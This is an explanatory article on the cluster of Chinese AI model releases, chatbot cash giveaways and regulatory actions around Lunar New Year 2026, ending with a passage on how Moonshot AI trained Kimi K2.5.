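# Chinese AI model releases around Lunar New Year 2026

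## The releases of early 2026 and the background to them

Chinese technology companies released at least eight large AI models between January 27 and February 16, 2026, in the weeks before Lunar New Year on February 17. Lunar New Year, or Spring Festival, is China's main holiday, and the public holiday began on February 15 that year. Six of the eight are language models, the kind of system behind a chatbot, and most of their makers promoted them for programming and multi-step office work. The other two generate video.

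The releases drew unusual attention because a model from the lab DeepSeek had surprised the AI industry and stock market investors a year earlier.

### DeepSeek's R1 and the holiday of 2025

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, nine days before that year's Lunar New Year. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out many intermediate steps before answering. This helps most in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek (2025) described R1's performance as on par with that of o1, the reasoning model OpenAI was then selling.

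R1 was also far cheaper than o1. Companies charge for language models by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word or part of a longer one. OpenAI charged $15 per million tokens sent to o1 and $60 per million that o1 wrote. R1's prices were $0.55 and $2.19, as VentureBeat reported, or about one twenty-seventh of o1's.

DeepSeek put R1's weights online under the MIT license, which permits almost any use. Weights, or parameters, are the billions of numbers that make up most of a language model and that the developer adjusts during training. With them, a company could run R1 on its own computers without paying DeepSeek. OpenAI kept o1's weights on its own servers, so customers could only send requests and pay for the replies. DeepSeek also allowed customers to train other models on R1's outputs, a practice called distillation. Developers usually call models like R1 open source,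 but "open-weight" is more exact, since they rarely publish the training data.

Investors had priced chipmakers on the assumption that leading AI would need ever larger amounts of expensive hardware. R1 put that assumption in doubt, especially because the US government restricted sales of the best chips to China. On January 27, 2025, shares in Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, fell about 17 percent, erasing nearly $600 billion of its market value. Investors may have drawn the wrong conclusion. A low selling price doesn't show what a model cost to develop, and cheaper AI may well lead people to use more of it, which would require more chips.

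In China, R1 set off a surge of people trying DeepSeek's chatbot over the holiday, and a year later ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent were hoping to repeat that surge, according to Huang and Yang in *ByteDance, Zhipu jolt AI model race ahead of Chinese New Year*, a Bloomberg report of February 12, 2026.

### The companies

According to IBM's *DeepSeek*, DeepSeek is a research lab in Hangzhou that grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund founded by three computer scientists in 2016. In early 2026 much of the industry was waiting for DeepSeek's next major model, V4, which did not come out until after Lunar New Year.

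Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, is a Beijing company that develops the GLM language models with Tsinghua University. It listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange on January 8, 2026, raising $558 million at a valuation of $7.1 billion, according to *GLM-5* (2026), an article from Hugging Face, the website where most developers of open models publish their weights.

MiniMax listed on the Hong Kong exchange on January 9, a day after Zhipu, and its shares rose 109 percent on the first day of trading. Former employees of SenseTime, a Chinese computer-vision company, founded MiniMax in 2021, and it makes video generators as well as language models, as The Decoder noted.

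Moonshot AI is a Beijing startup best known for its chatbot, Kimi. It was still a private company when its new model came out.

ByteDance owns TikTok and its Chinese counterpart, Douyin. Its chatbot, Doubao, led the Chinese market with 155 million weekly users in early December 2025, according to Caixin Global (2026). The language model that ByteDance released in February is called Seed2.0 in publications by the company's research team, Seed, and Doubao 2.0 as a product.

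Alibaba, an e-commerce and cloud-computing group, develops the Qwen models. It publishes the weights of many of them and also sells access to them through its cloud business.

The calendar below also includes Ant Group, an Alibaba affiliate that operates the payment service Alipay, and Kuaishou, which runs a short-video platform that competes with Douyin.

### The release calendar

All the open-weight models in the calendar use a mixture-of-experts design. Each model contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and a routing component selects a few of them to process each token. MiniMax's M2.5, for instance, has 256 experts and uses 8 per token, according to *MiniMax M2.5*, a page on the model by the cloud company Vultr. Only about 10 billion of the model's roughly 230 billion parameters are active for any one token.

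The total parameter count determines how much memory the model needs, because whoever runs it has to keep every expert loaded. The active parameter count largely determines how much computation each token takes, which in turn determines much of the model's speed and cost.

| Date (2026) | Company | Model | Type | Weights | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 27 | Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 | Language; also reads images and video | Open | 1 trillion | 32 billion |
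| February 5 | Kuaishou | Kling 3.0 | Video and images | Closed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| February 12 | Zhipu | GLM-5 | Language | Open | 744 billion | 40 billion |
| February 12 | MiniMax | M2.5 | Language | Open | 230 billion | 10 billion |
| February 12 | ByteDance | Seedance 2.0 | Video with sound | Closed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| February 14 | ByteDance | Doubao 2.0 (Seed2.0) | Language; also reads images and video | Closed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
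| February 16 | Alibaba | Qwen3.5 (397B-A17B) | Language; also reads images and video | Open | 397 billion | 17 billion |
| February 16 | Ant Group | Ling-2.5-1T | Language | Open | 1 trillion | 63 billion |

The five open models each use about 3 to 6 percent of their parameters at a time. The GLM-5 Team's *GLM-5* (2026), Zhipu's technical report, describes a model with twice the total parameters of GLM-4.5, which the company released in July 2025, while MiniMax kept M2.5 the same size as its predecessor, according to Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax M2.5* (2026). Ling-2.5-1T has the most active parameters, up from 51 billion in the previous generation, according to SGLang's *Ling-2.5-1T*.

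Doubao 2.0 is the only language model in the table with closed weights. Customers use it through ByteDance's apps or its API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. Both video models are also closed. *Chinese AI Rings in the Year of the Horse* (2026), a round-up of the season by the newsletter ChinaTalk, found much less agreement on openness among Chinese video developers than among language model developers.

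Home users can't run models this large, even when the weights are open. GLM-5 is a 1.51-terabyte download (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5*), and Hugging Face said even a compressed version needs at least eight of Nvidia's H200 data-center chips. Qwen3.5 takes up 807 gigabytes (Willison, 2026, *Qwen3.5*). The open license most directly benefits companies that have their own servers, and cloud providers that host the model and sell access to it. Everyone else uses these models over the internet, much as they would use a closed one, but can choose from more than one seller.

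The table uses the companies' own dates where they are available. Other sources put three of the releases a day earlier: Kimi K2.5 on January 26, GLM-5 on February 11 and Doubao 2.0 on February 13. Time zones probably explain the difference. Beijing is 13 hours ahead of New York in winter and 16 hours ahead of California, so a model released on Thursday morning in China reaches American developers on Wednesday evening. Consistent with this, NVIDIA, a Californian company, dates the Kimi K2.5 files to January 26, while Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* gives January 27.

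Some people used these models before their official release. On February 6, Zhipu put GLM-5 up for public testing under the name Pony Alpha, without identifying itself as the developer. The model was free to use on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many companies' models. It processed more than 40 billion tokens on its first day, according to Hugging Face, and users guessed that it might be DeepSeek's V4 or a version of Claude. Huang and Yang reported that clips from Seedance 2.0 were also circulating widely while ByteDance was still testing the model.

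The table omits several models. Alibaba and Baidu had unveiled Qwen3-Max-Thinking and Ernie 5.0 shortly before the February releases, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI companies rush to ship new models before Lunar New Year*. Ant Group released a reasoning model, Ring-2.5-1T, alongside Ling-2.5-1T. It had already released Ming-Flash-Omni-2.0, which handles speech and music, on February 11. Alibaba released its image generator Qwen-Image 2.0 the same week.

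Newer models soon followed. Zhipu's changelog, *New Released*, lists GLM-5.1 in April 2026, GLM-5.2 in June, and GLM-5.3 and a smaller GLM-5.3-Flash in August.

### Agents, harnesses and context windows

Developers promoted most of the language models in the calendar as good agents. An agent carries out a whole task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code, whereas a chatbot answers one question at a time. *Kimi K2.5 Creates Its Own Workforce*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how Kimi K2.5 handled the task of finding the top three YouTube channels in each of 100 subject areas. The model gathered information on each area, created 100 subordinate agents to search YouTube, and collected their findings in a spreadsheet.

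A language model produces only text, so it needs other software, called a harness, to open web pages or run tests. The harness carries out the model's requests and adds the results to the text the model sees next. The choice of harness affects how well the model does. When MiniMax tested M2.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues from open-source Python projects, the model solved 79.7 percent of them in a harness called Droid and 76.1 percent in one called OpenCode. MiniMax ran its main coding tests in Claude Code, a product of the US company Anthropic, whereas Moonshot AI used its own framework with a small set of tools, so it makes little sense to compare the two companies' published scores to the last percentage point.

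The text an agent accumulates has to fit into the model's context window, the number of tokens it can process at once. GLM-5's window holds about 200,000 tokens, or roughly 150,000 English words. Agents fill that space quickly because every web page and error message goes into it. M2.5 used an average of 3.52 million tokens per SWE-bench Verified issue, roughly 18 times what its window can hold, although much of that total will be the same text counted again each time the model reread it. Harnesses can make room in the window. In one web-search test, MiniMax's harness deleted the whole history whenever it passed 30 percent of the maximum context length, and the model continued without it.

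A larger context window is the more direct remedy. Ant Group lists a window of up to 1 million tokens for Ling-2.5-1T. The World Internet Conference reported that in February DeepSeek was quietly testing a chatbot with a 1-million-token window, up from 128,000. Users took that as a hint about V4.

Developers train models for this sort of work with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Programming suits this method because the scoring can be automated. When the model proposes a bug fix, it is rewarded if the fix passes the project's tests. DeepSeek had used reinforcement learning to train R1 to produce long chains of reasoning. By early 2026 the Chinese labs were applying it to whole tasks that involved using tools, and they could choose what to reward.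 Moonshot, for example, rewarded Kimi K2.5 for creating subordinate agents as well as for solving the problem correctly.

### The US models of the time

The Chinese companies compared their language models mainly with closed-weight models from three US companies. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 the same month (Caixin Global, 2026), and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December.

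Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026, in the middle of the Chinese releases. Moonshot had already published its comparisons, which used Opus 4.5. A week after Anthropic's release, Zhipu still compared GLM-5 with Opus 4.5, and Hugging Face pointed out at the time that Opus 4.6 was missing. MiniMax published on the same day as Zhipu and included Opus 4.6 in its comparisons.

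## Why companies and regulators act just before the holiday

No AI company appears to have said publicly that it chose its release date because of Lunar New Year. Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek did not reply when Reuters asked for comment on their upcoming models (Baptista, 2026, *A year on from DeepSeek shock*). The usual explanations are therefore inferences by journalists and analysts, and the release dates support some better than others.

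### Staff holidays and the audience at home

ChinaTalk argued that Chinese technology companies treat the holiday as a deadline because their staff are about to leave for the break. ByteDance, at least, planned around the date. In January, The Information's *ByteDance, Alibaba to Launch New Models in Race for AI Supremacy in China* (2026) reported, citing two people with direct knowledge, that ByteDance was preparing a language model, an image generator and a video generator for February. ByteDance then released the video generator Seedance 2.0, the image generator Seedream 5.0 Lite and the language model Doubao 2.0 on consecutive days, ending on February 14, the last day before the public holiday. The Decoder, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that Zhipu and MiniMax also planned to release models before the break.

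The holiday can't have been a strict deadline, though, because Alibaba released Qwen3.5 and Ant Group released Ling-2.5-1T on February 16, the second day of the public holiday. The headline of iTiger's *AI Division Staff Begin Post-Holiday Breaks After Intensive Spring Festival Campaigns* (2026) also suggests that some AI staff worked through the holiday and took their time off afterwards. That makes sense for companies that were promoting their chatbots heavily that week and needed staff to keep the servers running.

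ChinaTalk also argues that a release just before the holiday reaches people when the whole country is at home scrolling through social media. Lizzi C. Lee made a similar case in Asia Society's *China 5*, calling the holiday the most valuable time of year for Chinese technology firms to win regular users for their AI apps.

Official figures offer only weak support for this. China's industry ministry counted 8.783 million terabytes of mobile internet traffic during the 2026 holiday, 18.7 percent more than a year earlier (Internet Info Agency, 2026). But the 2026 holiday lasted nine days, one more than in 2025. If the ministry compared totals, the extra day alone would account for about two-thirds of the increase. Testing the argument would also require comparing the holiday with an ordinary week, not with the previous year's holiday. Xinhua's Zhou and Hu (2026) reported 596 million domestic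 tourist trips over the nine days, so many people weren't at home, though they could still use their phones.

The main AI models drew a lot of attention around the holiday. On the social network Weibo, 371 trending topics about them received 12.7 billion views between February 1 and 18, according to Deep News' *AI Giants Battle for Supremacy During Spring Festival* (2026). Qwen accounted for 190 of the topics. Alibaba was handing out shopping vouchers through the Qwen app for most of that time, so much of the interest may have been in the vouchers.

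The home audience explains the timing of some releases better than others. It fits Seedance 2.0, which makes clips that people share, and Doubao, which anyone can download, but fits GLM-5 and M2.5 much less well because their makers promoted them for programming. The Standard's *Chinese AI models festoon Spring Festival a year after DeepSeek shock*, a Reuters list of the season's releases, says MiniMax launched M2.5 on its website for overseas users. Many of those users had no holiday that week.

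### DeepSeek, shareholders and US rivals

Several commentators thought the other companies were copying DeepSeek. Wallstreetcn's *China's large model "Spring Festival 档" is launched* (2026) called DeepSeek's success over the 2025 holiday a textbook case and wrote that by 2026 everyone had learned the trick.

DeepSeek's R1 may well have made the 2026 rush bigger, but it can't have started the habit. Lim (2025), in *DeepSeek isn't China's only new AI model*, described a very similar rush before the 2025 holiday. MiniMax released its MiniMax-01 models about two weeks before Lunar New Year's Day, several days ahead of R1. Tencent followed with a 3D object generator, and Alibaba released Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads images, two days before New Year's Day. When these companies were preparing their releases, they couldn't have known how much attention R1 would get.

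Alibaba's next release in 2025 was probably a response to DeepSeek. The company released Qwen2.5-Max on Lunar New Year's Day and said it beat DeepSeek-V3 in almost every respect. Reuters called the timing unusual, because most of China was off work, and took it as a sign of DeepSeek's pressure on its domestic rivals (republished in Dawn as *Alibaba releases AI model it claims surpasses DeepSeek-V3*).

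In 2026, DeepSeek's rivals were worried about its V4 model. Reuters wrote that they hoped to steal the spotlight, or at least to avoid being caught off guard a second time. As early as January, IEEE ComSoc's *China's open source AI models to capture a larger share* (2026) noted that people widely expected DeepSeek's next flagship around Lunar New Year. A rival that believed this had a reason to release its own model first. This explanation fits the timing of Kimi K2.5 better than the others do, because the model came out three weeks before the holiday, too early to be explained by a last-minute deadline or an audience on holiday. The explanation is hard to test further because V4 didn't appear in February, so nobody can see how rivals would have reacted to it.

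Pressure from shareholders may also explain the timing. Zhipu and MiniMax had been public companies for only about five weeks when they released GLM-5 and M2.5. Finet (2026), a Hong Kong financial news service, named GLM-5 as the main reason for the surge in Zhipu's share price. On February 13, the day after GLM-5's release, a regulatory filing showed that Zhipu was planning a second listing in Shanghai, so the company had a lot to gain from a well-received model that week. But Moonshot AI and ByteDance, which were both private, also released models in the same three weeks.

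The timing of GLM-5 may also reflect how often Zhipu releases models. It released GLM-4.7 on December 22 and followed GLM-5 with three more numbered versions by mid-August. At about one model every two months, Zhipu would probably have had something to release around the holiday regardless of who owned its shares.

In January 2025, MiniMax-01 came out about a week before the US government announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI data centers, and R1 came out on January 20, the day before the announcement. These dates don't fit the view, held by some analysts that year, that the Chinese companies were responding to American ones. Ray Wang of Constellation Research told Lim that the Chinese releases were "obviously a psyops". Deepika Giri of the research firm IDC was more careful. She saw a need for China to reassert itself after Stargate but found it hard to say whether the companies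 had timed their models for the holiday.

The 2026 version of this argument has the same problem. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on February 5, after Kimi K2.5 and after The Information's report on ByteDance's plans. Training a large model takes far longer than the week between Opus 4.6 and GLM-5. At most, an American release could have led a Chinese company to release its own model a few days earlier, and there is no sign that this happened.

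Companies outside China also released models in these weeks. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) lists ten main open-weight releases between January 27 and February 17. Two of them came from companies with no obvious reason to time a release around the holiday, Arcee AI in the United States and Cohere in Canada.

### How unusual February was

Chinese companies release models all year, so a few would come out before the holiday by chance. Comparing February with another period in 2026 helps show whether it was unusual.

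In August, the Seoul Economic Daily counted ten models from nine Chinese AI companies since June. It didn't give a full list, but ITHome, a Chinese technology site, relayed the count in *70天超10款模型* (2026) ("More than ten models in 70 days") and drew up its own list of ten models from eight companies, covering June 1 to August 14. That is slightly less than one release a week, compared with nearly three a week in the release calendar for January 27 to February 16, which has eight models.

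The two lists cover different companies, and ITHome warned that its own was incomplete. A fairer comparison uses only the five companies on both lists: Alibaba, ByteDance, MiniMax, Moonshot AI and Zhipu. They released six of the listed models in the three weeks before Lunar New Year, compared with six in almost eleven weeks in the summer.

This comparison slightly exaggerates how unusual February was, because people chose those three weeks for being busy. The same five companies made three releases in the busiest three weeks of summer. February was still roughly twice as crowded, and the difference seems too large to be a coincidence. Levi Li (2026), in *Billions in cash, trillions in tokens*, called the February releases the most concentrated launch cycle to date in China's market for large models.

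Releases also clustered in summer, when the Lunar New Year could not have been the cause: five of ITHome's ten models arrived in the two weeks from July 31. Companies that compete closely may simply release models around the same time, and the holiday gives them a date to plan around.

### The cash giveaways

Some of the same companies also competed for users by giving away money in digital red envelopes. These are sums sent through a phone app, modeled on the paper envelopes of cash that Chinese people have long given each other at Lunar New Year.

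Tencent introduced digital red envelopes in 2014 on WeChat, its messaging app, as IMD's *The red envelope war in 2018* recounts. A year later it distributed them during the Spring Festival Gala, a television show that much of China watches on New Year's Eve. Viewers shook their phones for a share of 500 million yuan. Millions of people linked a bank card to WeChat, which suddenly gave Tencent a payment business that could compete with Alipay. Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, compared the move to the attack on Pearl Harbor. In 2016 Alibaba paid $41 million to take Tencent's place at the Gala.

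On January 26, 2026, Tencent's chief executive, Pony Ma, said the company hoped to use AI to repeat the success of WeChat's red envelopes eleven years earlier, according to *From red packets to real users* (2026), which cited the Chinese news site The Paper. This is the clearest statement of motive from any of the companies, though it concerns the giveaway, not a model release.

Four companies took part, and users had to do something different for each.

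Baidu started its giveaway on January 26 and pledged 500 million yuan, about $72 million. It handed out cash through its search app and its chatbot, Ernie, and its larger prizes included iPhones and televisions.

Tencent followed on February 1 with 1 billion yuan for users of its chatbot, Yuanbao. Registered users of these apps got daily chances at an envelope, which usually held only a few cents, and could earn more chances by chatting with the bot about the holiday (Malay Mail, 2026). Yuanbao's top prize was 10,000 yuan, and at least 16 people won it on the first day, according to CGTN (2026). Users could also share links to the giveaway with their contacts, but WeChat, which Tencent also owns, blocked the direct links on February 4. Tencent had to relaunch the giveaway with passwords instead of links.

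Alibaba made the largest pledge, 3 billion yuan (about $430 million), and tied it to shopping. From February 6, each user of the Qwen app got a 25-yuan voucher with no minimum purchase, enough for a cup of milk tea. Michigan Public's *China's AI chatbots are advanced and versatile* (2026), an NPR report, described how an order worked. The user typed a sentence such as "I want to order a milk tea", Qwen listed drinks from nearby shops, and the user chose one and said how they liked it. If the user had an Alipay account, Qwen already had the delivery address, and the user could pay with one tap in the app. Orders rose so sharply that some shops could not keep up.

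ByteDance came last, with a lottery for Doubao users from February 13 to 16. It offered cash prizes of up to 8,888 yuan, along with other prizes for the night of the Gala.

Some English-language reposts give sums ten times too large because they mistranslate *yi*, the Chinese unit for 100 million. A hasty translation turns Alibaba's pledge of 30 *yi*, or 3 billion yuan, into 30 billion yuan.

However, the companies probably spent more than they had pledged. Wallstreetcn's *The first AI Spring Festival battle, who won?* (2026) summarizes a Morgan Stanley analysis that put the four companies' total spending at over 8 billion yuan ($1.1 billion), including more than 5 billion by Alibaba. The bank calculated Alibaba's spending by multiplying about 200 million orders by 25 yuan, so that figure is too high if many customers ordered without a voucher or used only part of one.

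### What the giveaways did to user numbers

The giveaways briefly attracted very large numbers of people. The table combines two banks' figures from the research firm QuestMobile. The peaks come from Morgan Stanley, as reported by Wallstreetcn, and the monthly averages come from Nomura's *Monthly App Tracker* (Shi and Guo, 2026).

| Chatbot | Company | Money committed (yuan) | Average daily users, January | Daily users at peak | Average daily users, February |
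|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | ByteDance | over 1.5 billion (estimate) | 74.5 million | 144.5 million (February 16) | 95.8 million |
| Qwen | Alibaba | 3 billion | 5.7 million | 73.5 million (February 7) | 38 million |
| Yuanbao | Tencent | 1 billion | 7 million | 40.5 million (February 16) | 17.2 million |
| Ernie | Baidu | 500 million | 0.6 million | 0.8 million | 0.7 million |

Qwen gained the most, without a new flagship model. Its peak came on the second day of the vouchers, nine days before Alibaba released Qwen3.5. Morgan Stanley counted only 27 percent of that day's users as participants in the promotion. It is unclear why the others used the app, though some may have opened it for a free drink and given up before ordering.

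By February 23, people had bought 102 million drinks through Qwen. The new users placed an order and left, so average time in the app fell from 6.3 minutes a day before the promotion to 3 minutes in the week of February 16. Doubao's average fell much less, from 10.2 minutes to 8.7.

After the holiday, Yuanbao lost almost all the users it had gained, while Doubao kept some of its new users. Qwen kept the largest share of its new users, but Alibaba had extended the vouchers twice, the second time to March 3, the day Wallstreetcn published its summary. Morgan Stanley itself warned that the extension was keeping Qwen's numbers up.

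Li Hao, a 19-year-old delivery driver who normally used Doubao, told NPR that he tried Qwen for the milk tea. "After that, I didn't use it again," he said.

His case points to a weakness in the comparison with 2015. People who linked a bank card to WeChat for a few yuan had done the tedious part of joining a payment service that their friends also used, whereas someone who orders a free drink from a chatbot can easily go back to another one the next day. George Chen of the Asia Group, a consultancy, was more hopeful, telling NPR that "history is repeating" and that the earlier fight over payment apps had helped Chinese e-commerce to grow quickly. AI shopping as a whole may also grow quickly, even if a given app does not.

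### The Spring Festival Gala

The Spring Festival Gala is the best explanation for ByteDance's timing. State broadcaster CCTV airs it on Lunar New Year's Eve, and IMD put its audience at more than 700 million in 2018. A company that wants to appear on the show has to be ready by that night.

CCTV made ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine, the exclusive AI partner of the 2026 show, according to Inside Retail's *Billions in red envelopes*. ByteDance released Doubao 2.0 two days before the show and, during the broadcast, gave Doubao users the chance to win one of more than 100,000 prizes. Caixin's *ByteDance Joins Alibaba, Tencent in Lunar New Year AI Giveaway War* (2026) listed robots and cars among the prizes, several of which ran on Doubao's model, including Unitree robots that used it to speak. The prizes, which Morgan Stanley valued at around 1.5 billion yuan, therefore also served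 as advertisements.

Doubao handled 1.9 billion requests that evening, and ByteDance's model processed 63.3 billion tokens in its busiest minute. Caixin's *China's Tech Giants Wage Lunar New Year Subsidy War* (2026) reported that users generated over 50 million avatars and 100 million holiday greetings, so much of the use was for fun. The traffic still severely tested ByteDance's data centers, and the company could hardly have arranged such a test on another day.

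Robots were even more visible in the show, with machines from Unitree, Noetix, MagicLab and Galbot on stage. Unitree's robots performed backflips and kung fu, whereas in 2025, ChinaTalk noted, they had been stiff and had done little more than wave handkerchiefs. Searches for robots on the shopping site JD.com reportedly rose 300 percent from the month before, and orders rose 150 percent.

Baidu settled for a smaller stage, as the main AI partner of Beijing Satellite TV's own gala. Its chatbot gained hardly any users.

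### The market regulator's warning

ChinaTalk thought that regulators had learned to announce rules and penalties when public attention peaks, as companies do with their releases. Two agencies acted in the week before the holiday, but ChinaTalk cited no official saying that attention was the reason for the timing.

The State Administration for Market Regulation, which enforces competition and consumer law, called in seven companies on Friday, February 13, and published a statement the next day. *Market regulator asks internet giants to avoid aggressive promotions, cutthroat competition* (Cheng, 2026) lists them as Alibaba, ByteDance's Douyin, Baidu, Tencent, JD.com, the delivery company Meituan, and Taobao Flash Sale, Alibaba's rapid-delivery service. The regulator told them to obey the laws on unfair competition, prices, consumer rights and e-commerce. It also told them to curb aggressive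 promotions and end what Chinese officials call involution, competition so fierce that it erodes profits without producing anything new.

The simpler reading is that the regulator was reacting to the giveaways. Alibaba's vouchers had started a week earlier and had overwhelmed some shops, and all four companies giving away money through chatbots had to send representatives to the meeting. The law firm CMS's *China regulatory update* (2026) says only that the meeting "may have been related" to the AI red envelopes. Cheng's account of the statement doesn't mention AI.

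JD.com and Meituan seem to have been included because of an older dispute. They had spent much of 2025 undercutting each other in food delivery, and Global Neighbours' *Beijing pressures internet platforms to rein in cutthroat competition* recounts that the regulator had already summoned both in May and July of that year, together with Alibaba's delivery service Ele.me. Vouchers for delivered milk tea are as much a part of that dispute as of the competition over chatbots.

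On the same Friday, the regulator issued guidelines on monopoly law for online platforms. They identify eight high-risk practices, including selling below cost, according to Caixin's *China Takes Aim at Online Platforms' Monopolistic Practices* (2026). The regulator can hardly have drafted them in the week since Alibaba's vouchers began. It may have finished them earlier and waited for a suitable moment to release them, which would support ChinaTalk's view.

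The simpler explanation is that the regulator summons platforms when they offer discounts, whatever the season, and its actions during the rest of the year seem to support this. It summoned travel and delivery platforms in March and large platforms again around the "618" sales in June, as Caixin's *Beijing Summons E-Commerce Giants Over Excessive Competition* (2026) reported.

The February warning had little visible effect on Alibaba. On February 17, three days after the regulator published it, the company said it would extend its promotions.

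### The crackdown on unlabeled AI content

The other agency was the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Since September 1, 2025, Chinese rules have required labels on AI-generated content. Xinhua's *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026) describes a guesthouse owner in Lanzhou who drives a van. The month before the rules took effect, he posted an unlabeled AI video of his "new Maybach," and old friends called to ask him for loans.

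On February 12 the agency announced it had penalized 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items. The offenses included invented news and impersonations of public figures, according to TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026). *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin* (Yonnex Li, 2026) described this as the first major enforcement action the agency had disclosed since labels became mandatory. The action covered Weibo, WeChat, the video site Bilibili, and Douyin and Kuaishou, whose owners had each just released a new video generator.

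The companies' holiday campaigns explain the market regulator's actions but not the Cyberspace Administration's penalties, which had nothing to do with red envelopes. The agency can't have been reacting to the official release of Seedance 2.0 either, although ByteDance released it on the day of the announcement. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration published batch of typical cases* (2026) gives February 12 as the date the agency concluded its investigations, so it must have opened them earlier.

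A better explanation is that the agency routinely cleans up the Chinese internet before the holiday. In 2026 it announced a one-month campaign against low-quality AI material and content that stirs up negative feelings, such as boasting about wealth or discouraging marriage, according to MLex's *China launches one-month digital clean-up ahead of Lunar New Year* (2026). It had begun a similar month-long campaign in January 2025 to create a "joyous and harmonious" time online during the festival, according to China Daily's *Monthlong online safety campaign kicks off* (2025). The agency does care about the holiday audience, but its stated concern is what people will see online.

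The regulator kept enforcing the labeling rules long after the festival. On April 28 it announced action against three ByteDance apps, CapCut, Maoxiang and Dreamina, for failing to label AI content properly, as TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026) reported. A later campaign against harmful AI content removed or penalized more than 5.6 million posts and 49,000 accounts, as OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026) recorded at the start of September. That is about ten times as many posts as in February, and the campaign came months after Lunar New Year.

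## Kimi K2.5: training on text and images together, and running agents in parallel

Kimi K2.5 is the earliest model in the release calendar. Its main additions to its predecessor, Kimi K2, are the ability to take in images and video as well as text, and the ability to split a task among up to 100 subordinate agents working at the same time. In a technical report dated February 2, 2026, Moonshot AI described how it trained the model to do both.

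### From Kimi K2 to K2.5

Moonshot built K2.5 from a late checkpoint, or saved copy, of Kimi K2, the language model it had released in July 2025. K2 has 1.04 trillion total parameters, 32 billion of them active, and uses 8 of its 384 experts for each token. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that the model was originally trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. Moonshot then trained the checkpoint on about 15 trillion more, this time mixing text with images and video, roughly doubling the total.

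K2.5 has a vision encoder, a smaller network that converts pictures into a form the language model can process alongside text. For video, the encoder takes four consecutive frames at a time and averages them, so a video four times as long fits into the same context window. Moonshot built the encoder from an existing one, SigLIP, and trained it on images and videos paired with text, such as captions, before training it together with the language model. In the last stage of this joint training, Moonshot gradually lengthened the training examples to 262,144 tokens, the size of K2.5's context window.

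Images vary a lot in size, which can leave some chips idle while others finish. Moonshot AI spread the image processing evenly across all its Nvidia H800 chips and reported that the mixed training ran at 90 percent of the efficiency of text-only training.

### When to add the images

Developers have often trained a model mostly on text and added images late, in high proportions. Moonshot compared this approach with two alternatives, keeping the total number of text tokens and the total number of image tokens the same across all three training runs.

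| Images added | Share of images from then on | Visual knowledge | Visual reasoning | Reading text in images | Text knowledge | Text reasoning | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | 10% | 25.8 | 43.8 | 65.7 | 45.5 | 58.5 | 24.8 |
| Halfway through | 20% | 25.0 | 40.7 | 64.1 | 43.9 | 58.6 | 24.0 |
| After 80% of training | 50% | 24.2 | 39.0 | 61.5 | 43.1 | 57.8 | 24.0 |

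The early start beat the late one on all six measures, by 0.7 points (text reasoning) to 4.8 points (visual reasoning). Moonshot doesn't report repeating the runs, so the gaps of less than a point could be due to chance. The experiment also can't separate the effect of starting early from the effect of a low share of image tokens, because the total number of image tokens is fixed and a run that starts later has to use a higher share.

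The learning curves suggest a possible explanation. When Moonshot AI added images partway through training, the model's text scores dropped and then gradually recovered, so a model that gets images late has less training left in which to recover. There was no such drop in the run that included images from the start.

### Text examples first, then practice on images

After this stage, developers usually fine-tune a model on examples of good responses, including examples with images if the model needs to work with them. Moonshot used only text examples, which it produced with K2, K2 Thinking (a reasoning version of K2) and several in-house models. The examples taught K2.5 to handle images by writing Python code. For instance, K2.5 can estimate an object's size by writing code that turns the picture black and white and measures the object in pixels.

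In preliminary experiments, adding image examples made the model much worse at visual tasks that involve tools, though Moonshot AI published no scores for the comparison. The company suspected that its image examples weren't good enough. If so, better ones might reverse the result.

With text examples alone, the model sometimes ignored the picture it was supposed to look at. Moonshot corrected this with reinforcement learning on tasks that require the picture, such as counting objects, reading charts and solving illustrated science problems. Some of these tasks gave partial credit. In counting, for example, the reward depended on how close the answer was to the right number.

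This practice on images also raised the model's scores on text. Its score rose from 84.7 to 86.4 percent on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge across many academic subjects; from 84.3 to 86.4 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions; and from 56.7 to 58.9 percent on LongBench v2, which tests understanding of long documents. Moonshot thinks that practice at extracting information from images made the model more reliable on text questions that require a similar skill.

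The evidence for that explanation is weak. Moonshot doesn't report training another copy of the model with the same amount of extra reinforcement learning on text alone, which might have raised the scores just as much. The gains are also small. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so 2.1 points is about four of them. The results do suggest that a model can learn to use images without getting worse at text.

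Moonshot also looked for a way to shorten the model's reasoning, since users pay for every token. Models trained under a strict length limit tend to keep their reasoning short even when a hard problem needs more. Moonshot's method, Toggle, alternates between two training phases. In one, the model has a token budget for each problem, but the budget applies only once the model solves that problem often enough. In the other, the model can write up to the usual maximum length. When Moonshot tried this on K2 Thinking, the model's output shrank by 25 to 30 percent with almost no loss in accuracy.

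### How Agent Swarm divides a task

An ordinary agent works through its steps one at a time. If it has to check 200 web pages, the user has to wait while it checks them in turn, and the pages may overflow the context window. Moonshot launched an alternative, Agent Swarm, in beta on its website.

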